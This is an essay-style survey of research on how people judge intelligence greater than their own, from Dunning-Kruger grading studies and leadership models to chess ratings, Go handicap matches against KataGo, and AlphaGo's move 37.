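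Kleisner, Chvátalová and Flegr (2014), in *Perceived Intelligence Is Associated with Measured Intelligence in Men but Not Women*, cite correlations between judged and measured intelligence of 0.31 for close acquaintances and 0.38 for strangers who had watched a film of the person with sound. Strangers who watched without sound were not reliably accurate, so the useful information was probably in the speech. Bratko, Pocrnić and Butković (2020), in *Twins Assessing Their Own and Parental Intelligence*, give 0.29 for acquaintances. Both figures for acquaintances seem to come from the same German experiment, so they should not count as separate findings. Oddly, people who know someone well do no better than strangers, possibly because researchers often average the ratings of several strangers, which cancels out some of their individual errors.

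Kleisner and colleagues asked 85 people to rate the intelligence of 80 students from photographs. The averaged ratings tracked IQ for the men's faces but not for the women's. A single rater's scores for the men typically had a correlation of only 0.06 with IQ after the researchers controlled for attractiveness. Ratings of attractiveness and intelligence had a correlation of 0.76, although attractiveness had no detectable link with measured IQ.

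Agreement between judges does not show that they are accurate. Bratko and colleagues asked Croatian twins to estimate their parents' intelligence, and the twins' estimates correlated at 0.60, about twice the usual correlation between impressions and test scores. But the parents took no test, so there were no scores to compare the estimates with. Twins who grew up in the same house have seen the same behaviour and heard the same family opinions, so their agreement is partly like that between Goldman's guru and a disciple who believes whatever the guru says.

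### Whether it takes one to know one

These correlations pool judges of every level, so they cannot show whether less intelligent people judge worse. Christoph Heine and colleagues studied this in "The good judge of intelligence", published in *Intelligence*. As Hedrih (2026) describes in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*, 198 people, most of them university students, watched fifty one-minute videos. The people in the videos read a weather report aloud, described a recent enjoyable experience, explained the word "symmetry" or acted in a short role-play. After each video, the judges rated the person's intelligence on a five-point scale. The researchers had given the judges and the people in the videos the same three intelligence tests.

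Judges were more accurate if they were more intelligent, better at perceiving emotions or more satisfied with their lives. Gender, empathy, openness and social curiosity made no difference. Good judges relied on how clearly the person articulated and on the content and vocabulary of what they said. The effects were small. RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a forum post about the paper, reports that the correlation between a judge's intelligence and accuracy was about 0.21 and that no correlation exceeded 0.23.

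A correlation of 0.21 means that differences in the judges' intelligence accounted for about 4% of the differences in their accuracy. That is far from Socrates' view in the *Charmides* that only another doctor can recognise a doctor. The true effect may be larger, because students vary less in intelligence than people in general, and a narrower range of judges weakens the correlation. Accuracy here meant how well a judge's fifty ratings tracked the fifty scores, so a judge could do well by telling less intelligent speakers from average ones and still miss the difference between a clever person and a brilliant one, especially on a five-step scale.

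### Marking answers better than one's own

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested whether people notice superior work. They argue that in some fields people need the same knowledge to recognise a right answer as to produce one. For example, someone who does not know a rule of grammar will break it and also fail to notice when someone else follows it.

In one study, 84 Cornell students took a grammar test with twenty questions. Four to six weeks later, the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter came back, and each received five tests that other students had completed. They knew that the scores on these five tests had the same average and spread as the scores of all 84 students. They estimated how many questions each person had answered correctly, without an answer key. Then they saw their own test again and re-rated themselves.

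The marks that the weak students gave correlated at 0.37 with the true scores, compared with 0.66 for the strong students. The weak students' errors totalled 17.4 questions over the five papers, or roughly three and a half per paper, while the strong students' totalled 9.2, or roughly two per paper. The weak students had averaged 9.2 correct answers and the class 13.3, so most of the papers they marked were probably better than their own.

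Seeing this better work did not lead them to revise their opinion of themselves. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, gives the ratings before and after, as the percentage of fellow students that each group thought it had beaten:

| Group | What they rated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | Grammar ability | 66.8 | 63.2 |
| Bottom quarter | Test performance | 60.5 | 65.4 |
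| Top quarter | Grammar ability | 71.6 | 77.2 |
| Top quarter | Test performance | 69.5 | 79.7 |

Neither change in the bottom quarter was statistically reliable. On average, these students had actually beaten about 10% of their classmates. The strong students' estimates moved towards the correct figure of 89%. They had apparently assumed that everyone found the questions as easy as they did. Brian Hodges and colleagues found the same pattern in medical students who watched videotapes of other students interviewing patients. The best students raised their opinion of their own interviewing, while the worst did not change theirs.

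The weak students had some ability to judge quality, since their correlation of 0.37 is higher than the usual figure for impressions of intelligence. With 36 students and five papers per student, the difference between the groups only just reached statistical significance. The experiment supports the claim that weaker judges recognise superior work less accurately, but not that they cannot recognise it at all.

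Dunning later studied judges of all levels of ability. He and Jeremy Cone named the problem the Cassandra quandary, after the prophetess in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. In *Q&A*, an interview with SmartPlanet, Dunning describes the experiments. People took a logic test, then looked at other students' tests, which ranged from very bad to perfect, and estimated how many answers each student had got right. Nearly everyone recognised a paper with about four right answers out of twenty as poor, but on average they estimated that the perfect paper had only 12 or 13 right. Offering up to $50 for correct estimates did not make them more accurate, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

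Dunning thinks that people assume their own answers are right, and so mark a better answer wrong when it differs from theirs. Suppose a judge has 12 of the 20 answers right and marks other papers against his own. A perfect paper matches his on those 12 questions and differs on the other 8, so he gives it 12, which is close to the average that Dunning reports.

A judge who underrates the best paper can still rank it first, though. Suppose another student also has 12 right answers but makes mistakes unrelated to the judge's. Their papers will typically agree on about 7 correct answers and at most 3 wrong ones, so the judge gives this student 10 or fewer and ranks the perfect paper higher. He goes badly wrong when other students share his mistakes. He gives full marks to a paper with the same eight errors as his own, and logic puzzles often tempt many people into the same wrong answer. This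 may be why, according to Dunning, people agree on who performs poorly but not on who performs best.

Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, warns organisations that pooling opinions can mislead them, because too few people identify the best idea available. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that people share.

### The statistical criticism

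Kruger and Dunning's paper is best known for its findings about how people rate themselves, now called the Dunning-Kruger effect. Critics argue that statistics alone can produce much of this effect. On a logic test with twenty questions, students in the bottom quarter got about 10 right and those in the top quarter about 17, while both groups estimated their scores at about 14. Social Science Space (2023) calls this "not a terrible self-assessment by either group". The overestimation looks larger when students compare themselves with their peers, since the bottom quarter outscored about 12% of their peers but thought they had outscored 62%. A criticism published in Scientific American is that this measure grossly exaggerates the overestimation.

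If everyone guesses that they did fairly well, the bottom quarter will overestimate their scores and the top quarter will underestimate theirs, even if the weakest people are no worse than others at seeing their mistakes. Regression to the mean adds to the pattern, because some of those at the bottom had bad luck on the day and their guesses will tend to be closer to the average than their scores are. In 2020 Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested 929 people with methods designed to avoid these effects. Low scorers' self-estimates tracked their scores about as closely as high scorers' did, whereas Dunning's account predicts a weaker relation at the bottom.

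Kruger and Dunning had anticipated this objection. They replied that regression should make the top and bottom quarters misjudge themselves equally, whereas the bottom quarter's error was nearly four times the top's. This reply is weak, because regression combined with a general tendency to overrate oneself would also make the bottom quarter's error larger than the top's.

Their training experiment is a better answer. They gave 140 students ten versions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which the student must say which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. For example, the cards might show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule might be that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The right answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule, but people often choose A alone or A and 7. Students in the bottom quarter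 solved an average of 0.3 problems out of ten and thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then read a short lesson on how to test such rules, while the others did an unrelated task. Afterwards, all the students went back over their own answers and said which they thought were right.

Bottom-quarter students who had read the lesson correctly judged whether their answers were right for 9.3 of the ten, compared with 3.5 for those who had not read it. The trained students also lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0. Regression to the mean cannot explain this change, because the lesson did not alter the scores they were estimating. The experiment shows that, at least for this puzzle, not knowing the rule kept them from seeing their errors.

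Researchers designed a recent study of chess players to meet the critics' complaints, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*. They measured ability by official chess ratings, which the players knew, and registered their methods in advance with the Open Science Framework, an online research archive. In Dunning and Patton (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, Dunning reports that players tended to think their rating understated their true ability, by up to 180 points on average. Under the usual rating formula, a player 180 points stronger than an opponent should take about 74% of the points between them. The better players judged themselves more accurately, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* So people may not quite believe even a public record of their own wins and losses.

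The dispute matters less for recognising ability in others. When the weak students marked five grammar tests, Kruger and Dunning compared their marks with the tests' true scores, not with the students' opinions of themselves. If luck affected which markers were placed in the top and bottom quarters, it would, if anything, have made the two groups look more alike than they were.

### Why very intelligent people may lose influence

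People can also notice that someone is cleverer than they are and still decline to follow them. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed four models of this in 1985, each adding an assumption to the one before. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) describe the models and report the first direct test.

In the simplest model, people follow whoever solves problems better than they do. With a mean IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 16, someone at 100 is ahead of 50% of people, someone at 116 is ahead of 84%, and someone at 132 is ahead of 98%. In this model, a more intelligent leader always has more potential followers, but each further 16 points adds fewer of them.

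Simonton then added comprehension. He assumed that people can follow a leader only if they are no more than about one standard deviation, or 16 points, below. A leader at 108 has the most such people, since 38% of the population lies between 92 and 108. The next addition was criticism, from those who are cleverer than the leader and can expose his errors or offer themselves instead. Influence now depends on the share of people who can follow minus the share who can criticise:

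influence(z) = [Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)].

Here z is the leader's distance above the mean in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of the population below that point. Working this out for several leaders gives:

| Leader's IQ | Can follow (%) | Cleverer than the leader (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 | 50 | −16 |
| 108 | 38 | 31 | 7 |
| 119 | 31 | 12 | 19 |
| 130 | 16 | 3 | 13 |
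| 148 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

At the peak, if the leader were slightly more intelligent, the number of followers he lost would equal the number he gained plus the drop in critics. In symbols, 2φ(z) = φ(z − 1), where φ is the height of the bell curve, so z = ½ + ln 2, or about 1.19. The ideal leader therefore has an IQ of 119. A leader with an IQ of 148 has almost no critics, but only about 2% of people can follow him.

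Simonton's most general model is based on the particular group being led instead of the whole population. Under this model, a group with an average IQ of 110 has an ideal leader with an IQ of about 129. Antonakis and colleagues joke that Sheldon Cooper, a detached genius in a television comedy, could lead if his followers were clever enough.

The 16-point limit is crude, since nobody stops understanding at a fixed gap in intelligence. Simonton also assumed that leaders do not simplify what they say, because less intelligent listeners would find this condescending and more intelligent ones would find it unsophisticated, but teachers and doctors simplify every day. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if leaders could simplify successfully, comprehension would no longer matter and the simplest model would apply again. They also think that model fits best where the group mostly wants its problems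 solved.

Antonakis and colleagues recruited 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About eight subordinates, peers and superiors rated each manager's leadership anonymously, 2,905 raters in all. Only some of the managers took the 12-minute intelligence test, so complete data existed for 171. The researchers guessed that the average subordinate had an IQ of about 106. They added 18 points, or 1.2 standard deviations on the test's scale, and predicted that leadership ratings would peak for managers with an IQ of 124.

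Ratings of good leadership rose with managers' intelligence, peaked near an IQ of 120 and had started to fall by an IQ of 128. The downward bend was statistically significant on eight of the ten scales for good leadership, though one met only a lenient standard. Antonakis and colleagues also expected managers whose intelligence was far above or below the ideal to get higher ratings for bad leadership, such as neglecting their duties, but did not find this.

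The evidence for the fall at the top comes from few people. Given the average and spread of the managers' scores, only about ten of the 171 would have scored above the point where Antonakis and colleagues measured the decline. They also fitted a parabola, which must turn down somewhere if the gains shrink, so a levelling-off could look like a fall. They did not test the raters' intelligence, so the gap between managers and raters is an estimate.

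More importantly, the raters judged leadership, not intelligence. A subordinate might have thought a manager brilliant but too remote or hard to understand, and given a low rating for that reason. The results are evidence about whether people follow very intelligent colleagues, but they do not show that the raters failed to notice the intelligence.

Research on American presidents suggests that voters and historians can judge intelligent leaders very differently. Antonakis and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.55 between estimates of presidents' intelligence and historians' ratings of their performance, but the brightest presidents tended to win office by the narrowest margins. They quote the psychologist Cecil Gibb's cynical summary that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". Historians knew how each presidency had turned out, while voters had to choose beforehand.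 But the correlation could be somewhat inflated, because a president whom historians admire may also look more intelligent in the records researchers use to estimate intelligence.

### When one correct person convinces the rest

Simonton's model leaves out what happens when a cleverer person explains a solution and the others try to check it. Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist who studied problem-solving in groups, called a solution demonstrable if those who have it can show the others that it is right. In a 1986 paper with Alan Ellis he gave four conditions:

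1. The group agrees on a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic or logic.
2. The group has enough information to reach the solution within that system.
3. The members who are wrong know enough about the system to recognise the right solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member who is right has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

The third condition is easier to meet than finding the solution. Norman Maier and Allen Solem used a puzzle in 1952 that shows the difference. A man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. How much has he made? Many people say $10, because they think he lost $10 when he bought the horse back. Someone who has solved the puzzle can point out that he paid $140 in total and received $160, so he made $20. Anyone who can add can check this, including people who would otherwise have kept saying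 $10.

Maier and Solem's groups did better when they had a leader whose job was to make sure everyone was heard. Without one, a correct member in the minority could give up or never get the chance to explain, in which case Laughlin's fourth condition was not met.

Laughlin compared groups' answers with those their members had given alone, to see how many correct members a group needed to get the right answer. On mathematics problems, one was usually enough, a pattern he called "truth wins". On vocabulary, general knowledge and verbal analogies, one was often too few, and groups tended to need two. This makes sense, because someone who knows a rare word can't use reasoning to prove its meaning to people who have never seen it. A second member's agreement gives the others a reason to believe the answer, though not proof.

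David Moshman and Molly Geil tried the Wason selection task on groups in 1998. Only 3 of 32 students working alone solved it, or 9%, but 15 of 20 groups did. If each group had solved it whenever at least one member could have done so alone, the expected success rate would have been

1 − (1 − 0.09)ⁿ,

where n is the number of members. For groups of five or six this gives about 38% to 43%, well below the 75% that Moshman and Geil found. The numbers are small, but they suggest that members did more than pick out a ready-made answer. Some groups probably put the solution together from partial insights.

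Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier (2014) tested whether group members with the right answer might also persuade others by sounding confident. Participants read written arguments against their own answers, with no indication of how confident the writer was. Many people with wrong answers switched to the right one, while hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. In the group experiments, the member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when someone else was more confident. Many of those who had changed their minds then solved new problems of the same kind alone, so they had understood the argument rather than just given in to it.

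These findings are consistent with Dunning's because the judges in the two sets of studies had different information. The people who gave a perfect paper 12 or 13 out of 20 and the students who marked the grammar tests saw only answers, whereas group members could hear reasons and ask questions. Kruger and Dunning's training experiment is an intermediate case. A few minutes of explanation let students who had solved almost none of the logic problems mark their answers nearly perfectly.

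An explanation of this kind lets the weaker person judge directly. This becomes harder as the gap widens, because the listeners may lack the concepts that the third condition requires, or the demonstration may take longer than they have. In some fields people can see the result without any explanation. Kruger and Dunning doubt that many of their readers would challenge Michael Jordan to a game of basketball. They also describe a golfer who knows all about course management and club selection but hits his ball onto a parked car, while his partner drives 250 yards down the fairway.

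## A chess novice and a champion

Skill is harder to see in chess than in golf. A beginner can watch a whole game between masters without knowing who is ahead, although anyone can find out at the end who won. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used this to ask what a weak player believes when he thinks someone else is much stronger.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their levels apart. He can only guess that each will play the best move he himself can find, so in any given position he makes the same prediction for both. It is therefore not obvious what he could mean by saying that Kasparov is better.

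His answer is that the belief is about how the game will end. Each possible final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr. G. Someone who thinks Kasparov is the better player puts more probability on a Kasparov win, and the larger they think the difference in skill is, the more probability they put on it. They cannot describe the winning position in advance, but their belief has content because Mr. G might win and prove them wrong.

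Yudkowsky's second example is a drive to the airport in an unfamiliar city. A visitor whose friend is driving can predict that they will reach the airport, but not whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction. The visitor would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of town and took a different route. Astronomers, by contrast, predict where the planets will be by working forwards from their present positions.

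This works only if the visitor knows that the friend wants to get to the airport and can recognise the airport on arrival. An equally good driver with other plans would end up somewhere else. Observers also may not recognise a good solution until they see its results. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a sketch of an air conditioner. People in the eleventh century would not have recognised it as a clever way to cool a house, because they lacked the physics. They would presumably have noticed the cold air once the machine was running.

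Finally, the visitor has to believe that the friend has enough skill and local knowledge to find the way. Yudkowsky explains what a belief in superior ability predicts, but the evidence for that belief has to come from a record. A novice who had never heard of either player would have no reason to favour Kasparov over Mr. G. In practice, the novice favours Kasparov because of Kasparov's earlier results or a title won through them.

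### The same moves from a random player

Writers on AI use the term Vingean uncertainty for being unsure of a capable agent's actions but fairly sure of their outcome. A thought experiment about Deep Blue shows how odd this combination is:

1. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer gives every legal move a probability. If there are 20 legal moves and he has no idea which is best, he can give each of them 5%.
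2. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves by lottery, using exactly the probabilities that the observer would give for Deep Blue in the same position.
3. In every position, then, the observer has the same expectations about the next move of both players.
4. But he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

This looks like a contradiction. A game is a sequence of moves, so multiplying the probabilities of its moves should give the probability of the whole game. If the move probabilities are the same for both players against the same opponent, both should win equally often.

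A combination lock shows why there need not be a contradiction. Suppose one person knows the four-digit combination and another dials at random. An observer who does not know the combination gives every digit a 10% chance at each step, whoever is dialling. He still expects the first person to open the lock, and gives the second a one in 10,000 chance. He knows the first person's digits will be correct without knowing what they will be. In the same way, a chess novice knows that Deep Blue's moves will tend to be winning moves.

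The two cases differ in that the combination is a hidden fact, whereas the winning moves follow from the rules and the position, which the observer can see. He can't identify those moves only because his computing power is limited. If he could work through every continuation, he would know which moves win. He would then spread his probabilities less widely and would no longer expect the same moves from Deep Blue as from a lottery based on his old guesses.

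The observer should also react differently to a surprising move depending on who plays it. If Deep Blue plays a move that he thought was poor, it has probably found something he missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad one drawn at random.

*Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes the first reaction as a rare kind of respect. Someone playing Magnus Carlsen, another former world champion, who sees him make an apparent blunder looks for what they have missed instead of celebrating. The essay calls an agent "instrumentally efficient" relative to a judge when the judge cannot predict any of the ways in which the agent falls short of its goals. This requires a large gap in ability, because a moderately stronger opponent will usually win but will sometimes make blunders that the weaker player correctly identifies.

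A weaker player could roughly test a stronger player's skill by writing down every move that looks like a mistake and counting how many turn out to be mistakes. But respect for the stronger player can also become a habit of excusing every apparent mistake, like the sceptical theist's reply that any apparent failure may have a hidden purpose. In chess, results limit such excuses, because a player who keeps losing cannot have been making brilliant moves all along.

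### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also used a chess computer to explain how people predict complicated things, in his 1971 paper *Intentional Systems*. People can predict what the computer will do from its physics or its design. When both methods are too difficult, they can treat it as an agent with goals and information and expect it to act rationally. Dennett called this last method the intentional stance.

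Dennett's chess player works out the most rational move and expects the computer to make it. Yudkowsky's novice cannot find that move. He still assumes that the computer will act rationally, but he uses this assumption to predict only the result. The intentional stance is therefore useful even to someone who is much worse at the task than the agent, though his predictions are much less detailed.

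Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, says that we should describe something as a mind with goals only if this makes its behaviour simpler to describe and no other description does the job better. We can describe a coin that always lands heads without saying that it wants to. Talk of goals becomes useful when disturbing a system makes its next steps unpredictable but we can still predict where it will end up. For example, if the road is closed, a friend driving to the airport takes another road and still arrives.

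### When the goal is unknown

People know that a chess player wants to win, but they might not know a superintelligence's goals. The giant alien machine described earlier was an example of judging builders without knowing their purpose. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recognizing Intelligence*, asks how this is possible, since a machine can be well designed only for some purpose.

His explanation is that many different purposes raise the same smaller problems. Aliens with any lasting goal will have a use for parts that keep their shape, as hard metal does. Gears carry force from one place to another, and most randomly shaped objects would not mesh. An observer can recognise a good solution to one of these problems without knowing what the whole machine is for. This assumes that the aliens' goals have some order. If they wanted something new and random at every moment, no part would be more useful to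 them than any other, and the observer could not distinguish their machine from a heap of dirt.

Some readers of the essay reasonably objected that it came close to William Paley's argument that living things, like watches, must have a designer. Natural selection, which has no intelligence, has also produced gears, electrical conductors and shiny surfaces. An observer therefore needs to know what unintelligent processes can produce in that environment before he can rule them out. Good engineering shows that something selected the parts for what they do, but this is weaker evidence of a mind than it first seems, and even weaker evidence of a superior one. Another reader pointed out that a bomb does its job by flying apart, so parts that hold together are not a sign of good design in every machine.

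Yudkowsky also proposed a measure of how much selection a result shows. It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a way of counting them. If N outcomes are possible and n of them are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, then

optimisation power = log₂(N / n),

measured in bits. Each extra bit means that the agent has hit a target half as large. Take eight numbered cards, which can lie in 40,320 different orders, and suppose the goal is to put them in sequence. Only one order is perfect, so achieving it takes log₂(40,320), or about 15.3 bits. If the agent leaves two neighbouring cards the wrong way round, there are eight orders at least as good (the perfect one and seven with a single such swap), and the result is worth 12.3 bits.

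The measure has several weaknesses as a test of intelligence. It ignores effort, so someone who shuffles the cards until they fall in order gets the same 15.3 bits as someone who sorts them in half a minute. Money and power can also produce unlikely results, as an early reader objected. Yudkowsky answers that intelligence is efficient optimisation across many domains, so the resources an agent uses must count too. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of this and other proposals, compares the outcome with a default, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing or had acted in a standard way. The score then depends on the choice of default.

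Another reader pointed out that an unlikely result can be evidence against an agent. A result worth 10 bits would arise by chance only once in 1,024 attempts, but if any agent that might have been there would have achieved at least 100 bits, this result is evidence that no agent was there. As with Goldman's agreeing experts, the observer has to compare how likely the result is with an agent and without one.

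We also cannot use the card example to tell a child from a superintelligence if both sort the cards. Nobody can do better than perfect order, so each gets 15.3 bits.

### How ratings separate players

Chess has a measure that does not depend on the number of possible positions. The Elo system, which tournament organisers use to rank players, compares them by their results against each other. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half, and the formula for a player's expected score per game is

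expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Two equal players expect 0.5 each. A player who is 200 points ahead expects about 0.76.

Regan (2015), in *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, puts an adult beginner at about 600, a typical grandmaster at 2500 and Carlsen, who was then world champion, at 2850. Suppose a novice rated 800 wants to find out which of two players is better, when one has a rating of 2500 and the other 2800:

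| Player | Opponent | D | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2500 | −1700 | 0.00006 |
| 800 | 2800 | −2000 | 0.00001 |
| 2800 | 2500 | 300 | 0.85 |

The novice can expect one point in about 18,000 games against the grandmaster and one in 100,000 against the champion. At ten games a day, the first point against the grandmaster would take almost five years. The formula is probably unreliable for rating gaps this large, because a beginner's rare points would come more from events such as an opponent's illness than from skill at chess. Even so, the novice will in practice lose every game to both players and learn nothing about which is stronger.

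This is an example of saturation, which occurs when all sufficiently strong agents get the same score on a test, so the test can no longer distinguish between them. Both masters get a perfect score against the novice, and so would a superintelligence.

One remedy is to have the two masters play each other. The stronger player should average 0.85 points per game, so a fairly short match can show which one is stronger. Leaving draws aside, a result of nine wins and one loss is about 35 times as likely if the winner is 300 rating points stronger than if the players are equal. A spectator can draw this conclusion from the final score without understanding the moves.

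Results let us compare chess players who never meet. László Mérő counts the steps between a beginner and the champion, where at each step the better player scores about 75%. Regan gives 11 steps for chess, from a rating of 600 to 2800, and more than 20 for Go. Each player only needs to play others of similar strength, and even a beginner can read the full ranking.

Regan also notes that only differences between ratings are meaningful, and that ratings rest on small samples, since 100 games in a year is a lot for a player, while a good opinion poll often needs 1,200 people. By 2015, chess programs had ratings of 3200 or more, but these came largely from games against other programs. So subtracting Carlsen's rating from a program's gives only a rough idea of the gap unless enough humans and programs have played each other.

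### Handicaps

The other remedy is to make the test harder for the stronger side. If Carlsen starts without a rook, he will probably still beat anyone who is not a chess master, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. The more pieces he has to give up before the games become even, the larger the gap. The weaker player can measure the gap this way without understanding how Carlsen wins.

Go players have recently tried this against a program. In level matches in 2016 and 2017, the champions Lee Sedol and Ke Jie together won one of eight games against AI. In July 2026 the South Korean Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, with a two-stone handicap. This gave him a starting lead of about 17 points, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026) in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*. He lost the first game badly and won the second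 by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points, as the South Korean journalist 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

The handicap made a close contest of one that the program would almost certainly have won, so its size gives some indication of the gap, but the time limits also matter. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. In *Go Lives*, Lantz describes casual online games in which professionals also start with two stones but have only a minute per move. Another program, FineArt, wins about 90% of these. The apparent gap between people and programs therefore depends on how long the people have to think.

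The newspaper also describes how respect for a stronger player affects the game. When an AI starts a fight or leaves a weak group of stones undefended, its opponent is almost certain that it has a good continuation ready. Human players therefore tend to avoid fights and try to protect their handicap lead. An AI with this reputation might benefit from a move that was a mistake.

### Whether the tester has to be close

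The preprint *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025) argues that a cognitively distant judge cannot rank intelligent agents both accurately and efficiently. It treats general intelligence as consistent success across a wide range of situations. A judge could in principle go through the agent's whole environment and check its responses independently, but this would be extremely slow. According to the preprint, any shortcut requires a strong cognitive connection between judge and agent. In a later version of the idea, *Inferential Proximity and Efficient Evaluation of Intelligence* (2026), a judge's accuracy declines gradually as the agent's experience and ways of interpreting it diverge from the judge's own.

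Chess ratings support part of this. Ignoring draws, the information one game gives about the difference in strength is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is a player's expected score. This is 0.25 for equal players and about 0.00006 for the novice against the grandmaster. The novice would need roughly 4,400 games to learn as much about the grandmaster's rating as a player of the grandmaster's strength would learn from one.

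However, a novice can rely on players of similar strength to test each other and then read their scores, without having to play any of them. People could rank strong AI systems in the same way if the systems competed in a domain where people could see who had won, even if no human could win a game against any of them. The preprints raise a more serious concern about general intelligence, because most of life has no agreed rules for winning, and an agent may work in situations that its human judges never see. In those situations, the judges would also have to trust whoever did the scoring.

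### Move 37

Professional Go players have already had to judge a program stronger than they were. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in a five-game match in Seoul. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* reports that towards the end of the first game, Michael Redmond, a commentator with the highest professional rank, still called it "very close". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, was shaking his head because he knew that AlphaGo was winning. Lee then resigned, which made the result clear even to observers who, like Redmond, had misjudged the position.

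The match's most famous moment was AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. It was a type of move called a shoulder hit, but played further from the edge of the board than usual. A viewer in the discussion *What was so great about Move 37* recalls that Redmond put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere, apparently assuming that someone had entered the move wrongly. The viewer remembers commentators first assuming there was an error, then not understanding the move, then calling it bad, and finally wondering whether they had been wrong. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. According to one verdict in an online exhibition by Google Arts & Culture, no experienced human player would ever have made the move.

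AlphaGo won the game, which did much to change the professionals' minds. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) gives the version of the story that most people remember, in which the move proved decisive because the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later.

KataGo's main developer gives a less dramatic account in the same discussion. By the estimates of modern, stronger programs, move 37 was good but hardly changed AlphaGo's chances, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about equally good. Before any search, a recent version of KataGo's neural network gives move 37 a probability of about 25%, which makes it a fairly natural move for the program. The developer thinks it was surprising because professionals in 2016 did not yet have a feel for the kind of position it led to.

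The developer's account is better supported because it rests on an analysis of the position rather than on who won. A win is evidence of how well someone played over the whole game, but much weaker evidence about any one move. The professionals were right to conclude from AlphaGo's results that it was stronger than they had thought, but they had less reason to conclude that its strangest move was its best. AlphaGo could also go wrong. Lee won the fourth game after a surprising move of his own, and the developer says that top professionals can still sometimes outcalculate the best programs in sharp tactical fights.

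Players have since learned from the programs, with varying degrees of understanding. Scientific American describes a study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, who used a Go program to rate 5.8 million human decisions, simulating 10,000 continuations after each. After superhuman programs appeared, the study found, professionals made better decisions and played more previously unrecorded moves. But an average amateur in the discussion of move 37 says that some openings disappeared at his level because players had heard they were bad, without understanding why. Even top professionals do not understand all of AI's moves, according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted by towforce (2026) in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*. One of them says she learns from AI more by developing an intuition than by reasoning through each move.

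### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knew

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people some of the chess knowledge of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. AlphaZero had already beaten Stockfish, one of the best conventional chess programs.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched these numbers for patterns that could explain why AlphaZero chose one plan over another, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept only patterns that contained something found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. They also tested whether another AI system that did not already use a concept could learn it from examples. For the concepts that passed, they made puzzles from positions that showed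 the idea clearly.

Four grandmasters took part, three of them with ratings between 2700 and 2800 and one just below. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred line of play, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

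| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ended up on the same square, but Black's pawn had advanced and left the king less safe. In one continuation, this allowed White to give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained why the pawn's advance helped White. This player had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before, and solved two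 of four new ones afterwards.

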